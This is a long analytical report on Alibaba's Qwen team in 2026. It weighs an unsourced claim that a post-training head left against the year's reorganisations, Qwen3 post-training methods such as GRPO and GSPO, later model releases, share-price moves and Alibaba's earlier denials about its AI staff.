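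The new group may also have had a more practical purpose. The AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin's *Alibaba Overhauls Its AI Strategy in High-Stakes Agent Race* (2026) gives a utilisation rate of 50 percent over the Lunar New Year and attributes it to separate units keeping resources to themselves. If this refers to computing capacity, as seems likely, the Qwen team was short of chips while other chips in the company sat idle. The shortage that employees complained about on 4 March would then have arisen partly because units did not share, which a single manager could fix.

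Zhou Jingren's authority over the models grew again on 8 April. Wu turned Tongyi Lab into a full business unit under Zhou Jingren and made him chief AI architect on a new technology committee, which Wu chaired, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026). He also lost some of his reach, because Li Feifei replaced him as chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. Investors liked the news, and Alibaba's Hong Kong shares closed 6.75 percent higher that day.

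Two months later he lost the model team altogether. On 8 June Alibaba merged the Tongyi unit with Future Life Lab, a group from its shopping business, to form Token Foundry under Wu. DIGITIMES Asia's *Alibaba puts CEO directly in charge of new unit* points out that both groups had been developing video models, so the merger could reduce duplicate work. Zheng Bo, who had overseen Future Life Lab, brought its video model and a model that generates open worlds into the new division. DoNews' *成立Token Foundry事业部，阿里大模型加速冲刺SOTA* (2026) explains that Token Foundry sits inside Token Hub, alongside the unit that runs the Qwen app.

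Zhou Jingren became chief scientist of the whole group and founded a research institute. 凤凰网's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026) called the chief scientist post the highest academic title in Alibaba's technical system and a recognition of his work. TMTPost's *高管花式退场，阿里AI不需要“一号位”* reported that outsiders were calling the move 明升暗降, a promotion in appearance but a demotion in fact. He had certainly lost the team, but it is much harder to know whether Alibaba meant to sideline him. A chief executive who wants to run the models personally has to move whoever runs them now, even someone he values.

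In September Alibaba put Liu Dayiheng in charge of the Qwen language models, two employees told The Information, a subscription technology publication, for *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. They said the appointment had made the team's leadership clearer after several reorganisations. Six months after putting the staff's questions to Wu, Liu held much of Lin's old job. His appointment makes it harder to argue that Alibaba was pushing out everyone from the original team.

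### Why did Lin leave?

Lin's farewell gave no reason, so the explanations come from others. The best-supported explanation is that Alibaba was about to reduce his role. LatePost linked the resignation to the plan to split Qwen by function, which would have left Lin managing less. Two unnamed sources gave China Daily a similar account, and one said Lin had resigned after refusing a change to his responsibilities (Cheng Yu, *Sources*, 2026).

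LatePost's sources saw a successful team being broken up, while China Daily's described an expansion to bring in more senior researchers. China Daily is state-owned and published its article to counter talk of turmoil, so its sources may well have been close to management. Both sets of sources still agree that there was a dispute over Lin's role, and that agreement is more valuable because people defending the company had little reason to invent one.

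The plan also went against Lin's ideas about building models. He had argued for a year that pre-training, post-training and infrastructure staff should work more closely together. Suppose post-training shows that a model keeps misreading tables. A team that does both stages can put more tables into the next pre-training run, while separate departments have to agree on it first and may have different deadlines. But a company with several model teams may pay for the same work several times. Among Alibaba's rivals, ByteDance organises its main models by training stage, according to LatePost, while Tencent has brought training and infrastructure under one manager.

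Willison suspected that Alibaba had put a new researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, though he said he had not confirmed it. 36Kr reported that Zhou Hao's role was still under discussion, which suggests that Alibaba had not made a final decision. But Willison's suspicion gave English-speaking readers an early impression that Zhou had displaced Lin.

There is less evidence for the internal race that an insider described to Yicai, since that anonymous person is the only source. Lu reported that the same insider said the results of Lin's rival, Steven Hoi, had been disappointing and that Lin's team had delivered Qwen3.5. Lin therefore seems to have been winning, which makes it less clear why the race would have led Lin to leave. Someone who is winning may still leave, especially if the company keeps adding opponents, but the insider did not claim that Lin had given this as a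 reason.

Qwen employees talked more about scarce resources. 36Kr put the core team at slightly more than 100 people, or a few hundred including the rest of Tongyi Lab. ByteDance's Seed, which does similar work, reportedly had close to 2,000, though Caixin's digest gives ByteDance 1,500. The shortage is well established, because Zhou Jingren acknowledged it in front of the staff, but its connection with Lin's resignation is not. By Zhou Jingren's account, the team had been short of resources for a long time, and Lin had stayed and delivered several generations of models despite that. The shortage may have made Lin more willing to leave, but it doesn't explain why he left in March.

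The last explanation is commercial pressure. LatePost reported that people inside Alibaba had asked whether giving models away reduced what the company could earn by selling access to them, and that some executives had called Qwen3.5 a "half-finished product". Lu pointed out that Qwen led in downloads but was missing from the top five in one week of February on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models.

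It is less clear how badly Alibaba's business was doing. Lu cites the research firm IDC, which gave Alibaba Cloud 27 percent of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025 and ByteDance 49.2 percent. Caixin's digest cites another firm, Omdia, which put Alibaba first for the same period, with 35.8 percent. The two firms presumably counted different things, and an executive could have used either figure to argue for or against leaving the Qwen team alone.

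Alibaba responded to this explanation directly, telling China Daily that it had never assessed the model team on commercial measures such as daily active users, the number of people who open an app on a given day (Li, 2026, *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM*). It said the aim was to make the models as intelligent as possible. This may well be true, but the pressure LatePost described was broader. Executives can press a research team to bring in revenue without giving it a target for user numbers, for example by asking it to help sell cloud services.

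These explanations can all be partly right. An employer that wants more revenue from its models may reorganise the people who build them, and a leader already short of staff may take the loss of part of the team badly. There is fairly good evidence that Lin resigned during a dispute over what his job should be. That matters for the November article because the dispute was specific to Lin, and Zhou Hao had arrived as part of the change that Lin rejected.

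### Where they went, and who wanted them

Lin started a company, Pragmatik Labs, and announced it in August. Its main operating entity in China dates from 13 May, about ten weeks after Lin resigned, according to registry data reported in China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026). The company is based in Shanghai and is developing agents that work both on computers and in the physical world. The venture capital firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG led the first investment, and Tencent, one of Alibaba's main competitors, joined them. A 10-billion-yuan fund financed entirely by the Shanghai government also invested, according to Dina's *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (2026).

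According to TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026), investors valued Pragmatik Labs at $2 billion in August and at $5 billion in a second round, which Bloomberg reported on 20 November. The article about Zhou appeared a week later. Readers had just seen how much a former Qwen leader's company could be worth, and could easily imagine the current head of post-training being tempted by something similar. The coverage of the March resignations gives no destination for Yu Bowen or Li Kaixin.

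Competitors had been hiring from the team for some time. Zhou Chang, an earlier technical head of Alibaba's large models, joined ByteDance in 2024 to work on its Doubao models. According to the AI-generated notes on Caixin's 4 March report, Alibaba responded with arbitration over a non-compete agreement, a contract that bars someone from working for a rival for a set period. Researchers who know of that case have a reason to keep a new job quiet.

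After Lin resigned, Omar Sanseviero, a senior member of Google DeepMind's developer team, publicly invited "Qwen friends" who wanted "a new home to build great models" to get in touch, TechNode reported. An AI executive at ByteDance told 36Kr that Lin was worth at least $100 million, though this was an offhand opinion and not an offer. Caixin's April digest reported that Tencent was advertising the most jobs in foundation models and often doubling people's pay. Zhou Hao, who had worked at Meta and Google DeepMind, would have been an obvious person for any of these companies to approach, but none of this coverage reports that one did.

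### How much does this add to an unsourced report?

The year's events make a departure plausible, but they are weak evidence that one named person left in a particular week. If half the senior members of a team leave in a bad year, the chance that any one of them leaves in a given month is still only about 4 percent on average. Readers who remembered March were right to think that Zhou could have left, but they needed evidence from the article itself to think that he probably had. None of the outlets that covered the article described any.

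A plausible background also makes false stories easier to believe. Someone inventing a departure for clicks would choose a team that people already thought was unstable. TMTPost's commentary of 14 June found almost the same pattern in Lin's exit, the removal of the head of Alibaba's office app DingTalk, and the rumour that Zhou Jingren had resigned. The first two had happened. Alibaba denied the third the same day, but the commentary used it as further proof of a trend.

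Zhou Hao's position also differed from that of the people who left in March. LatePost noted that Lin and Yu had worked on Qwen from its early days. The restructuring reduced Lin's job but gave Zhou Hao an opening. By November, however, Zhou Jingren, whom Zhou Hao had reported to when he joined the lab, no longer ran the model team, and one of the people who had questioned Zhou Hao's arrival led the language models. A reader could see a plausible motive for leaving in this, but it would be a guess. The published accounts don't describe any quarrel between Zhou Hao and Liu.

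The real departures were also better documented. Lin announced his own exit, colleagues posted about it, and LatePost and 36Kr quoted several people with knowledge of the team. Alibaba confirmed it the next day. Even for the September appointment, which came from unnamed employees, the newsroom that reported it stated how many sources it had. The coverage of the November article mentions nothing comparable. This is only weak evidence against the article, because Zhou had been at Alibaba for less than a year and had a much smaller public following than Lin, so a resignation could have stayed quiet for longer.

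The misspelt name seems even less of a reason to doubt the claim given the reports from March. Geopolitechs called Hui Binyuan "Huibin" and Zhang called him "Hui Bin", but both were right that he had gone to Meta.

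## How much does Qwen depend on whoever runs post-training?

Qwen would probably lose some time if its head of post-training left, but it could keep training models. The team has published much of its method, and dozens of people have worked on it. It would be harder to replace the head's judgement about which problems to train on, how to score the answers and when a model is good enough.

### The four stages of Qwen3

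*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of Qwen's post-training. The team put the largest Qwen3 models through four stages, then used them to train the smaller ones.

In the first stage, the team trained the model on worked examples of long reasoning. They collected problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science, each with a verified answer or, for code, a set of tests. They used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to remove problems that were hard to check or that it could solve without writing out its reasoning. Another model, QwQ-32B, wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. The team discarded solutions that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed, and people checked the answers by hand where QwQ-32B kept failing.

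Yang and colleagues used this stage to teach the model to work through problems, but kept it short to leave room for the model to find better approaches in the next stage. They don't say how many examples they used.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with answers that software could check. The team chose problems that were new to the model, as hard as possible without being hopeless, and spread over many subjects. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 percent, or from about 21 of the 30 questions to between 25 and 26. A set of problems small enough for one person to read through had a large effect, so choosing them well is an important part of the job.

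The third stage taught the model to answer directly as well, because long reasoning is useful for a proof but wasteful for a request to translate a menu. The team trained the model on a mix of reasoned answers, generated by the second-stage model, and direct answers to everyday requests. Users could then switch the reasoning on or off with a short command. The model could also give a sensible answer when software cut its reasoning short, although the team had not trained it to do that.

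In the fourth stage, the team used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, keeping to a format and using software tools. It scored some answers with fixed rules, some by having a model compare them with a reference answer, and others with a reward model trained on people's preferences. For agent tasks, the model being trained took a whole series of actions in a working environment and received feedback from it.

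Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, after each of the last three stages. These are its scores with reasoning switched on:

| Test | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Recognising false premises (CounterFactQA) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
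| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

The last two tests are Alibaba's own, so outsiders cannot easily check them. The model became much better at following instructions and using tools, but slightly worse at difficult mathematics and programming. Yang and colleagues suspected that the broader training had weakened its specialised skills, but accepted the loss because they wanted a more versatile model.

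### Teaching the smaller models

The Qwen team trained six smaller Qwen3 models by distillation from larger models instead of through the four stages. Each small model first trained on answers the larger models had generated. It then generated its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each possible next token closer to a larger model's.

Yang and colleagues compared this second step, distillation, with reinforcement learning. They started both from the same version of an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour). Distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth of the computing time.

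They also measured the share of questions the model got right at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left it at 90 percent, while distillation raised it to 93.3 percent. They took the increase as a sign that distillation had widened the range of problems the model could solve, though it amounts to one question on a 30-question test.

Distillation carries the effects of the post-training team's decisions from the large model to the smaller ones. If the large model has a flaw, such as padding its answers, the small ones may well copy it. But once the large model works well, the team can produce the smaller ones cheaply with a procedure it has already written down.

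### How does group-based reinforcement learning work?

For the second stage, the team used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and software gives each one a reward. Training then depends on how each answer compares with the rest of its group, which the method expresses as an "advantage":

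advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a problem four times, and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25. The right answer is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Squaring these distances gives 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.433. The right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.58. (Some software divides by three instead of four when it averages the squares, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

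Training makes the tokens in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The rarer result gets the larger adjustment. If three of the four answers had been right, each right one would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73.

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. Problems that are too easy or too hard therefore waste computing time. The right difficulty also changes during training, because the model may soon always solve a problem that it now solves once in four attempts.

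### What did GSPO change?

Writing answers is slow, so the team has the model write many at once and then updates the model several times before it writes more. After the first update, the remaining answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older version.

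Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that this correction does not work. Such a ratio is meant to be averaged over many samples, but GRPO has only one sample for each position in the text. The ratios therefore add noise, which builds up over a long answer and can ruin the model. The Qwen team had seen this happen, and often could not recover the model even by going back to an earlier saved version and changing the settings.

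Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer. It multiplies the tokens' ratios together, then takes the square root if there are two tokens, the cube root if there are three, and so on. If an answer has two tokens with ratios of 1.25 and 0.8, GRPO gives the first over 50 percent more weight than the second. GSPO takes the square root of 1.25 × 0.8, which is 1, and gives both tokens a weight of 1. The formula for the advantage stays the same, so the right answer in the example above still gets an advantage of 1.73.

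When text has become too unlike what the current model would write, GRPO leaves out single tokens, while GSPO again treats the answer as a unit and leaves out all of it. In Qwen's tests, GSPO ignored roughly a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still trained the model more efficiently.

The change was especially useful for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts, or "experts". Zheng and colleagues found that after one adjustment to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 10 percent of the experts it used for the same answer were different. This made the ratios for single tokens fluctuate. The team had dealt with this by recording which experts the old version used and forcing the new version to use them too, but that took extra memory. GSPO removed the need for this workaround.

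Other researchers have since questioned why GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports almost the same results from training a Qwen3 model with and without the ratio as a weight, so leaving out the outlying answers may account for most of the benefit. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, but a new head of post-training could use it as easily as anyone who was at Qwen when the team developed GSPO.

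Yu Bowen, who headed post-training until March, was one of the GSPO paper's two corresponding authors, and Junyang Lin was also among its twelve authors. Both have left Alibaba, but the method is public and any large laboratory can use it.

### What did later Qwen reports change?

The team soon stopped building both ways of answering into every model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes later versions of Qwen3 that always reason. It also notes that Qwen credited GSPO with keeping reinforcement learning stable for Qwen3-Next, a later mixture-of-experts model.

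*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a shorter, three-stage programme for Qwen3-VL, which handles images and video. The team first trained the model on examples, with separate sets for the versions that reason and those that answer directly. They then used distillation, followed by reinforcement learning. The distillation used only text but also improved the model's reasoning about images.

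*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) explains that the team also reused Qwen3's two distillation steps for Qwen3-Omni, a model that handles sound as well. Qwen3 scored the new model's answers to general tasks, and an older model that could read images scored its answers to visual ones.

By February 2026, the team was using reinforcement learning for long programming tasks. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), a model could take up to 200 turns to repair a piece of software, and a script then ran tests and reported a pass or fail. Before training, the team removed tasks that were too easy or too hard. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from about 32 to 42 percent on a test of software repair in several programming languages. The team then applied the method to its flagship at the time, Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

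This is close to what Zhou Hao reportedly did at Google, but Qwen had chosen the direction before he joined. In May 2025, Yang and colleagues were already planning to spend more computing power on training agents this way. These papers therefore mostly describe the work of the team he joined.

### What does the head of post-training decide?

The papers show what decisions somebody has to make, but not who made each one. A head of post-training probably leaves many of them to others, but would normally be responsible for the result.

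Besides picking good problems for the training data, the head of post-training has to divide a limited amount of training between skills that compete, as mathematics and tool use did in Qwen3. A company that mainly wants to sell agents to businesses might accept a larger loss in mathematics than a university laboratory would.

Decisions about rewards are riskier, because a model learns whatever earns a high score. If the people who rate answers prefer long ones, the reward model will score long answers higher, and the finished model will write three paragraphs where one would do. Yang and colleagues noted that well-designed rules can prevent this kind of problem, but rules can't measure whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Someone has to read the answers and notice when the scores are rising but the model is getting worse.

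The head also has to decide how to use the team's computing power. Distilling the 8-billion-parameter model instead of using reinforcement learning freed more than 16,000 GPU hours for other work. Alibaba's senior managers decide the size of the team's share, which employees complained about in March.

Before a release, someone must choose which saved version of the model to release and which weaknesses to tolerate. Whether to publish the weights is more of a business decision. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, "unlike earlier Qwen flagships" (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). But the first Max model with public weights was Qwen3.8-Max, in August, so this is less of a break than it sounds. Alibaba also plans to publish the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models, according to 东方财富网.

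Many people share the knowledge behind these decisions. The Qwen3 report lists 60 core contributors. They include Lin, Yu and Hui Binyuan, who all left in early 2026, but also Liu Dayiheng, who took charge of the language models in September. Other contributors may have left without the press noticing.

A departure would do the most damage in the middle of a large training run. The people in charge may have to judge from a few odd numbers whether a model is about to collapse, and a wrong guess can waste weeks of work on thousands of chips. Someone who has seen a collapse before is more likely to stop the run in time. Colleagues could also follow the departing head to a new employer.

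### Did Qwen fall behind after March?

In March, according to Cheng, an investor told 36Kr that if "this group really leaves", Qwen could lose at least six months to a year while Alibaba rebuilt the team. Most of the group does not seem to have left. Alibaba denied a mass resignation, and Liu stayed. The releases since then give some idea of what happened after Qwen lost its technical leader and its head of post-training in the same week, but they can't show whether the investor was right about losing the whole team.

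The team released four small Qwen3.5 models on 2 March, two days before news of Lin's resignation broke. It is unclear what else Alibaba released that spring, though there could have been versions between 3.5 and 3.8. Qwen3.8-Max followed in August, about five months after the resignations. It was a larger model built on the Qwen3.5 design, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

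Alibaba let some customers try Qwen4-Max from 11 November and opened it to everyone on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Qwen4-Max was a bigger technical change. It has as many parameters as Qwen3.8-Max but uses 71 billion of them for each token instead of 95 billion. The team also redesigned three parts of the model, including its attention mechanism, which determines how the model relates different parts of a text to each other.

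These dates make a very long delay unlikely. If Qwen3.8-Max had been six months late, it would have been due in February, the month Alibaba presented Qwen3.5. If Qwen4-Max had been a year late, it would have been due before Qwen3.5. A delay of two or three months is quite possible, but outsiders could not have detected it because Alibaba had not published a schedule.

A model can also come out on time but be worse than it would have been. Alibaba said Qwen4-Max scored near the top of coding tests, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). But by PyTorchKR's count, Qwen4-Max came first in only four of the 16 tests in Alibaba's announcement, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot led the others.

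Qwen was still producing competitive models, but it was behind at least one Chinese rival. Qwen4-Max scored 43 points on the independent Artificial Analysis index, three fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Qwen3.8-Max had come seventh on Artificial Analysis's general index. These results don't show how much Qwen improved between August and November, because one is a score and the other is a rank, which also depends on what competitors released.

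Qwen4-Max was also much cheaper to use. On Alibaba's own test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67. Better post-training may have contributed, because a team can train a model to reason more briefly, and the new model needed 24 to 35 percent fewer tokens per task. But even a 35 percent saving would only cut the cost to about $2.88. Alibaba had also cut its prices, by 25 percent for input and by 70 percent for input its servers had recently processed and stored.

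### Why can't the releases show one person's effect?

After March, Qwen had a new technical leader, a new division and a chief executive who ran that division himself. By November, its flagship model also had a new design. Any of these changes could have made the models better or worse, and the published scores show only their combined effect.

It is also unclear whose work the scores would measure. If Zhou took over from Liu in the spring, he could have influenced both Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max. If he took over in late September, he had about seven weeks before the general release of Qwen4-Max.

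Yu's departure is the closest precedent for losing a head of post-training. Qwen released two flagships in the next nine months, but Liu was there to stand in. The team might handle another departure worse if Liu were too busy running the whole project to stand in again, or better if Zhou had trained a deputy.

A proper comparison would give teams under the old and new heads the same pre-trained model and the same computing power to post-train it. No company is likely to pay for that. Comparisons with Qwen's next model will be harder still, because Alibaba is training it on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports that Eddie Wu disclosed this on 19 November. If that model is late, the new hardware could be the reason.

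### Did the share price react?

Alibaba's shares rose 7 percent in Hong Kong on 27 November, the day of the article and the denial, according to 格隆汇's *港股收评* (2026). The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies listed there, rose 6.45 percent, its biggest daily gain of the year. So Alibaba beat the index by only about half a percentage point.

China's cabinet, the State Council, set off the rally by promising stronger support for the stock market, including purchases by state-backed investors (曾, *港股午后“火箭发射”！恒生科技狂飙6%创年内纪录，“国家队”加力稳市了*, 2026). Mainland shares also jumped, with Shenzhen's main index rising 7.2 percent (Yicai Global, *China Stocks Surge as State Council Vows Stronger Measures*, 2026).

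The timing doesn't suggest that the denial had much effect either. Prices rose sharply when trading resumed after lunch, according to 东方财富网's *国常会重磅定调！加力发挥“国家队”稳市作用 恒生科技指数午后拉升超6%* (2026). Hong Kong's afternoon session starts at 13:00, and the earliest timestamped report of the denial is from 13:41. Alibaba had been up almost 3 percent earlier in the day, which 中金在线's *港股异动丨多重催化助推！阿里巴巴拉升涨近3%* (2026) linked to Guangdong province's plan to expand computing capacity.

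Half a percentage point is also well within the normal range for Alibaba, as two other days that month show:

| Date in November 2026 | Alibaba | Hang Seng Tech Index |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | −6.76% | −2.36% |
| 20 November | more than +3% | −3.78% |
| 27 November | +7% | +6.45% |

The figures for 12 November come from 金融界's *港股收盘* (2026). On 20 November, investors were responding to Alibaba's quarterly results, according to 曾's *港股全线回调恒指周跌超5% 阿里财报亮眼逆势涨逾3% 南向资金单日抄底118亿港元* (2026). Cloud revenue from outside customers had grown 64 percent in a year. Real news about the AI business can therefore move Alibaba's shares several percentage points relative to the market.

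Alibaba's share price could still have dipped briefly when the article appeared. To check, an analyst would need minute-by-minute prices and the time of publication, which is not publicly known. Finding no dip would not show that investors considered Zhou unimportant, because most of them may never have seen the article and others may have waited for Alibaba to respond.

There is even less evidence for March, because Cheng's account of the resignations includes no share price. The jump in Alibaba's shares on 8 April, when the company reorganised Tongyi Lab, means little without data on how the market moved that day.

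Alibaba's shares fell 8.29 percent in November, while the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 2.21 percent, according to 金融界's *港股11月收官* (2026). The article about Zhou cannot explain much of that gap, because it came out on the last Friday of the month, with one trading day left.

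## How have Alibaba's other denials about its AI staff held up?

None of the three denials Alibaba issued about its AI staff earlier in 2026 has turned out to be false. But only the June denial, about Zhou Jingren, closely resembles November's, because it also concerned a named person who was supposedly leaving. The others concerned a mass resignation at Qwen in March and a former executive's return in September.

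A denial can be true and still mislead. Suppose a restaurant's head chef and two cooks quit, and a rumor spreads that the whole kitchen staff has. The owner can truthfully deny that the whole staff quit, and customers may conclude that the chef is still there. It can also be true but misleading to say that someone has not left when they have resigned and are working out their notice.

### March: a "collective resignation"

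On 5 March, Alibaba responded to online rumours that Qwen's core team had resigned together and that the company was retreating from open models. It said the team remained stable, there had been no mass resignation and all Qwen products were working normally, Cheng Yu reported for China Daily.

By then Lin and Yu Bowen had resigned, and 36Kr reported that many younger researchers had too. Alibaba confirmed Lin's exit to its staff on the same day it denied a collective resignation.

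Whether that denial was accurate depends on how many people left, which is not publicly known. Few people would call five departures from a core team of slightly more than 100 a mass resignation, but most would probably use the term for thirty departures in one day.

A commentary that DoNews carried on 24 June claimed that the team had lost nearly half its strength overnight. It gives no source, and it dates Lin's resignation to April in one passage and early March in another. If fifty people had left, the press would probably have named more than a handful of them. The writer may have meant only senior staff, since Qwen lost the heads of the whole project, post-training and coding within about two months.

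Later events fit the denial fairly well, since Liu Dayiheng stayed and the team released a new flagship in August. An outsider could better estimate the losses by comparing the 60 core contributors listed in the Qwen3 report with those in a later report, although such lists often include people who left after doing the work.

The claim that the team "remains stable" is harder to check because the phrase has no agreed meaning. Alibaba had reorganised its AI teams three times by early June, so the claim was wrong if "stable" meant that things would be calm, though it was probably right if the word meant that most people had stayed.

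Alibaba also said in March that Qwen would continue its open-source strategy. It has only partly kept that promise. It published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August but withheld those of Qwen4-Max in November.

Finally, Alibaba denied in March that it planned commercial targets tied to user numbers. A DoNews column argued in September that the company now judged its AI business by how many tokens it sold and no longer by test scores. Even if the column is right, the denial could still be true, because a target for token sales is different from one for user numbers.

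The reports of the March statement mention no threat to sue.

### June: Zhou Jingren's resignation

The rumour that Zhou Jingren would leave began on 9 June, the day after Alibaba made him chief scientist. Someone claiming inside knowledge told Bianews about it that day and again the next. His departure was the only new claim in the tip, which otherwise matched the reorganisation Alibaba had announced on 8 June. Bianews doubted the story at first, but took it more seriously after posts began to spread at about 11 p.m. on 12 June, partly because different sources now seemed to agree. Those sources may not have been independent, because the tipster could also have written some of the posts.

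The next morning DoNews repeated a more specific claim from an account called 智能纪元AGI, that Zhou Jingren had submitted his resignation and Alibaba was still processing it. TMTPost carried the same claim that day and noted that Alibaba had not responded. Nobody claimed that he had already left.

Alibaba responded on 14 June, but news outlets quoted its reply differently. Yicai quoted the company as calling "Zhou Jingren resigns" (周靖人辞职) pure rumour. Eight minutes later, National Business Daily published almost the same reply with "leaves" (离职) in place of "resigns" (辞职). Southern Metropolis Daily also printed "resigns". That wording contradicts the rumour directly, while the version with "leaves" could have been literally true even if Alibaba was already processing his resignation. Alibaba's press staff may have used different words with different reporters, and most readers would have understood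 both the same way.

Alibaba also said that people had been organising the rumour's spread online in recent days, and asked the public not to pass it on. It made this accusation without naming anyone, publishing evidence or threatening to sue. The repeated tips to Bianews could have come from an organised campaign, or from one employee who believed the story and wanted it published.

The DoNews commentary of 24 June described Alibaba's two-day delay in replying as telling. The weekend explains much of the delay. The posts began to spread late on a Friday night, and Alibaba replied about 39 hours later, on Sunday afternoon.

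Zhou Jingren was still chief scientist almost three months after the denial. On 10 September he joined a panel on AI agents at a Shanghai conference with Han Xinyi, chief executive of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. The DoNews column that mentions the panel also notes that he was missing from the speaker list of Apsara, Alibaba's annual cloud conference, where he had presented important AI products in each of the previous three years. His absence is unsurprising, since he no longer ran the model team. As of 6 December there was no public report that he had left, but the latest dated evidence that he held the post is from September.

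His appearance in Shanghai in September counts strongly against the rumour. Chinese law normally lets employees leave on 30 days' written notice, so a resignation submitted by 13 June should have taken effect by mid-July. The appearance doesn't quite prove that the denial was true, because he could have submitted a resignation, as rumoured, and later withdrawn it.

### September: Chen Hang's return

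Chen Hang, whose nickname at Alibaba is Wuzhao, founded the company's office app, DingTalk, in 2014. He later left to start his own company, and returned as DingTalk's chief executive in spring 2025. On 4 June 2026 a DingTalk employee posted a 75,000-character farewell essay on Alibaba's internal network. It described, among other things, midnight checks on who was still at work. Six days later Alibaba's partnership committee, its highest decision-making body, publicly criticised DingTalk's management. Chen was out of the job less than 24 hours later, LatePost reported.

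Alibaba announced this change itself, and public records support it. On 23 June Chen gave up his posts as legal representative, director and manager of a DingTalk company, according to IT之家's *钉钉前 CEO 陈航（无招）卸任公司法定代表人、董事、经理* (2026). The company register can't show whether Zhou Hao had left, because it does not list the heads of research teams.

It is much less clear that Chen left Alibaba. Tencent News wrote that he became an adviser on frontier technology to the group, and 三言财经 wrote that Alibaba had moved him to group level for another post. The Business Times' headline, *Alibaba’s DingTalk chief departs after debate erupts over AI strategy* (2026), could easily suggest that he had left the company.

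On 9 September, media outlets claimed that Chen had returned to Alibaba and joined the unit behind Qwen Office, the company's AI product for office work, with his rank and pay unchanged. Bianews said the company was still discussing his duties, and did not claim that he would run the product. Yicai pointed out that DingTalk is part of the same unit, so he would have been returning to his old surroundings.

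Alibaba replied that the report was untrue and that Wuzhao had not returned to the Qwen Office unit, according to 叶. This sounds like a denial of the whole story, but its only specific claim is about one unit, and that claim would be true if Chen was working as an adviser elsewhere in Alibaba. The detail about unchanged rank and pay also fits someone who had never left the payroll better than someone the company had just rehired. Yicai's headline made the denial broader than Alibaba's own words by saying that the company had denied Chen's "return" and leaving out the unit. Alibaba also did not say whether it planned to bring him back later.

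Eight days after the denial, Chen joined the board of Baiwang, a Hong Kong-listed tax software company. Baiwang had proposed him as a non-executive director on 31 August, and its shareholders approved the appointment on 17 September with no votes against, according to 超角度's *10万年薪！钉钉创始人无招最新去向，钉钉前VP也一同加盟* (2026).

Outsiders can infer little from this about whether he still worked for Alibaba. The post pays 100,000 yuan a year and involves no daily management, so he could hold it alongside another job. Alibaba also owns shares in Baiwang, and large shareholders often place their own employees on boards. But the career summary in Baiwang's notice lists no Alibaba post for him after June.

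As of 6 December, there was no public report that Chen had joined Qwen Office, and the seat on Baiwang's board was his latest known position, so the denial has held up. But it is less well tested than the June denial, because an advisory role at a company as large as Alibaba could go unnoticed for months. Alibaba did not threaten to sue over this story either.

### How much can three cases show?

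Three denials that held up are too few to show that Alibaba's denials are reliable. If a quarter of a company's denials were false, three in a row would still be true about 42 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). If half were false, three in a row would be true one time in eight. If only the June case is similar enough to count, a company whose denials were false half the time would have a 50 percent chance of matching Alibaba's record.

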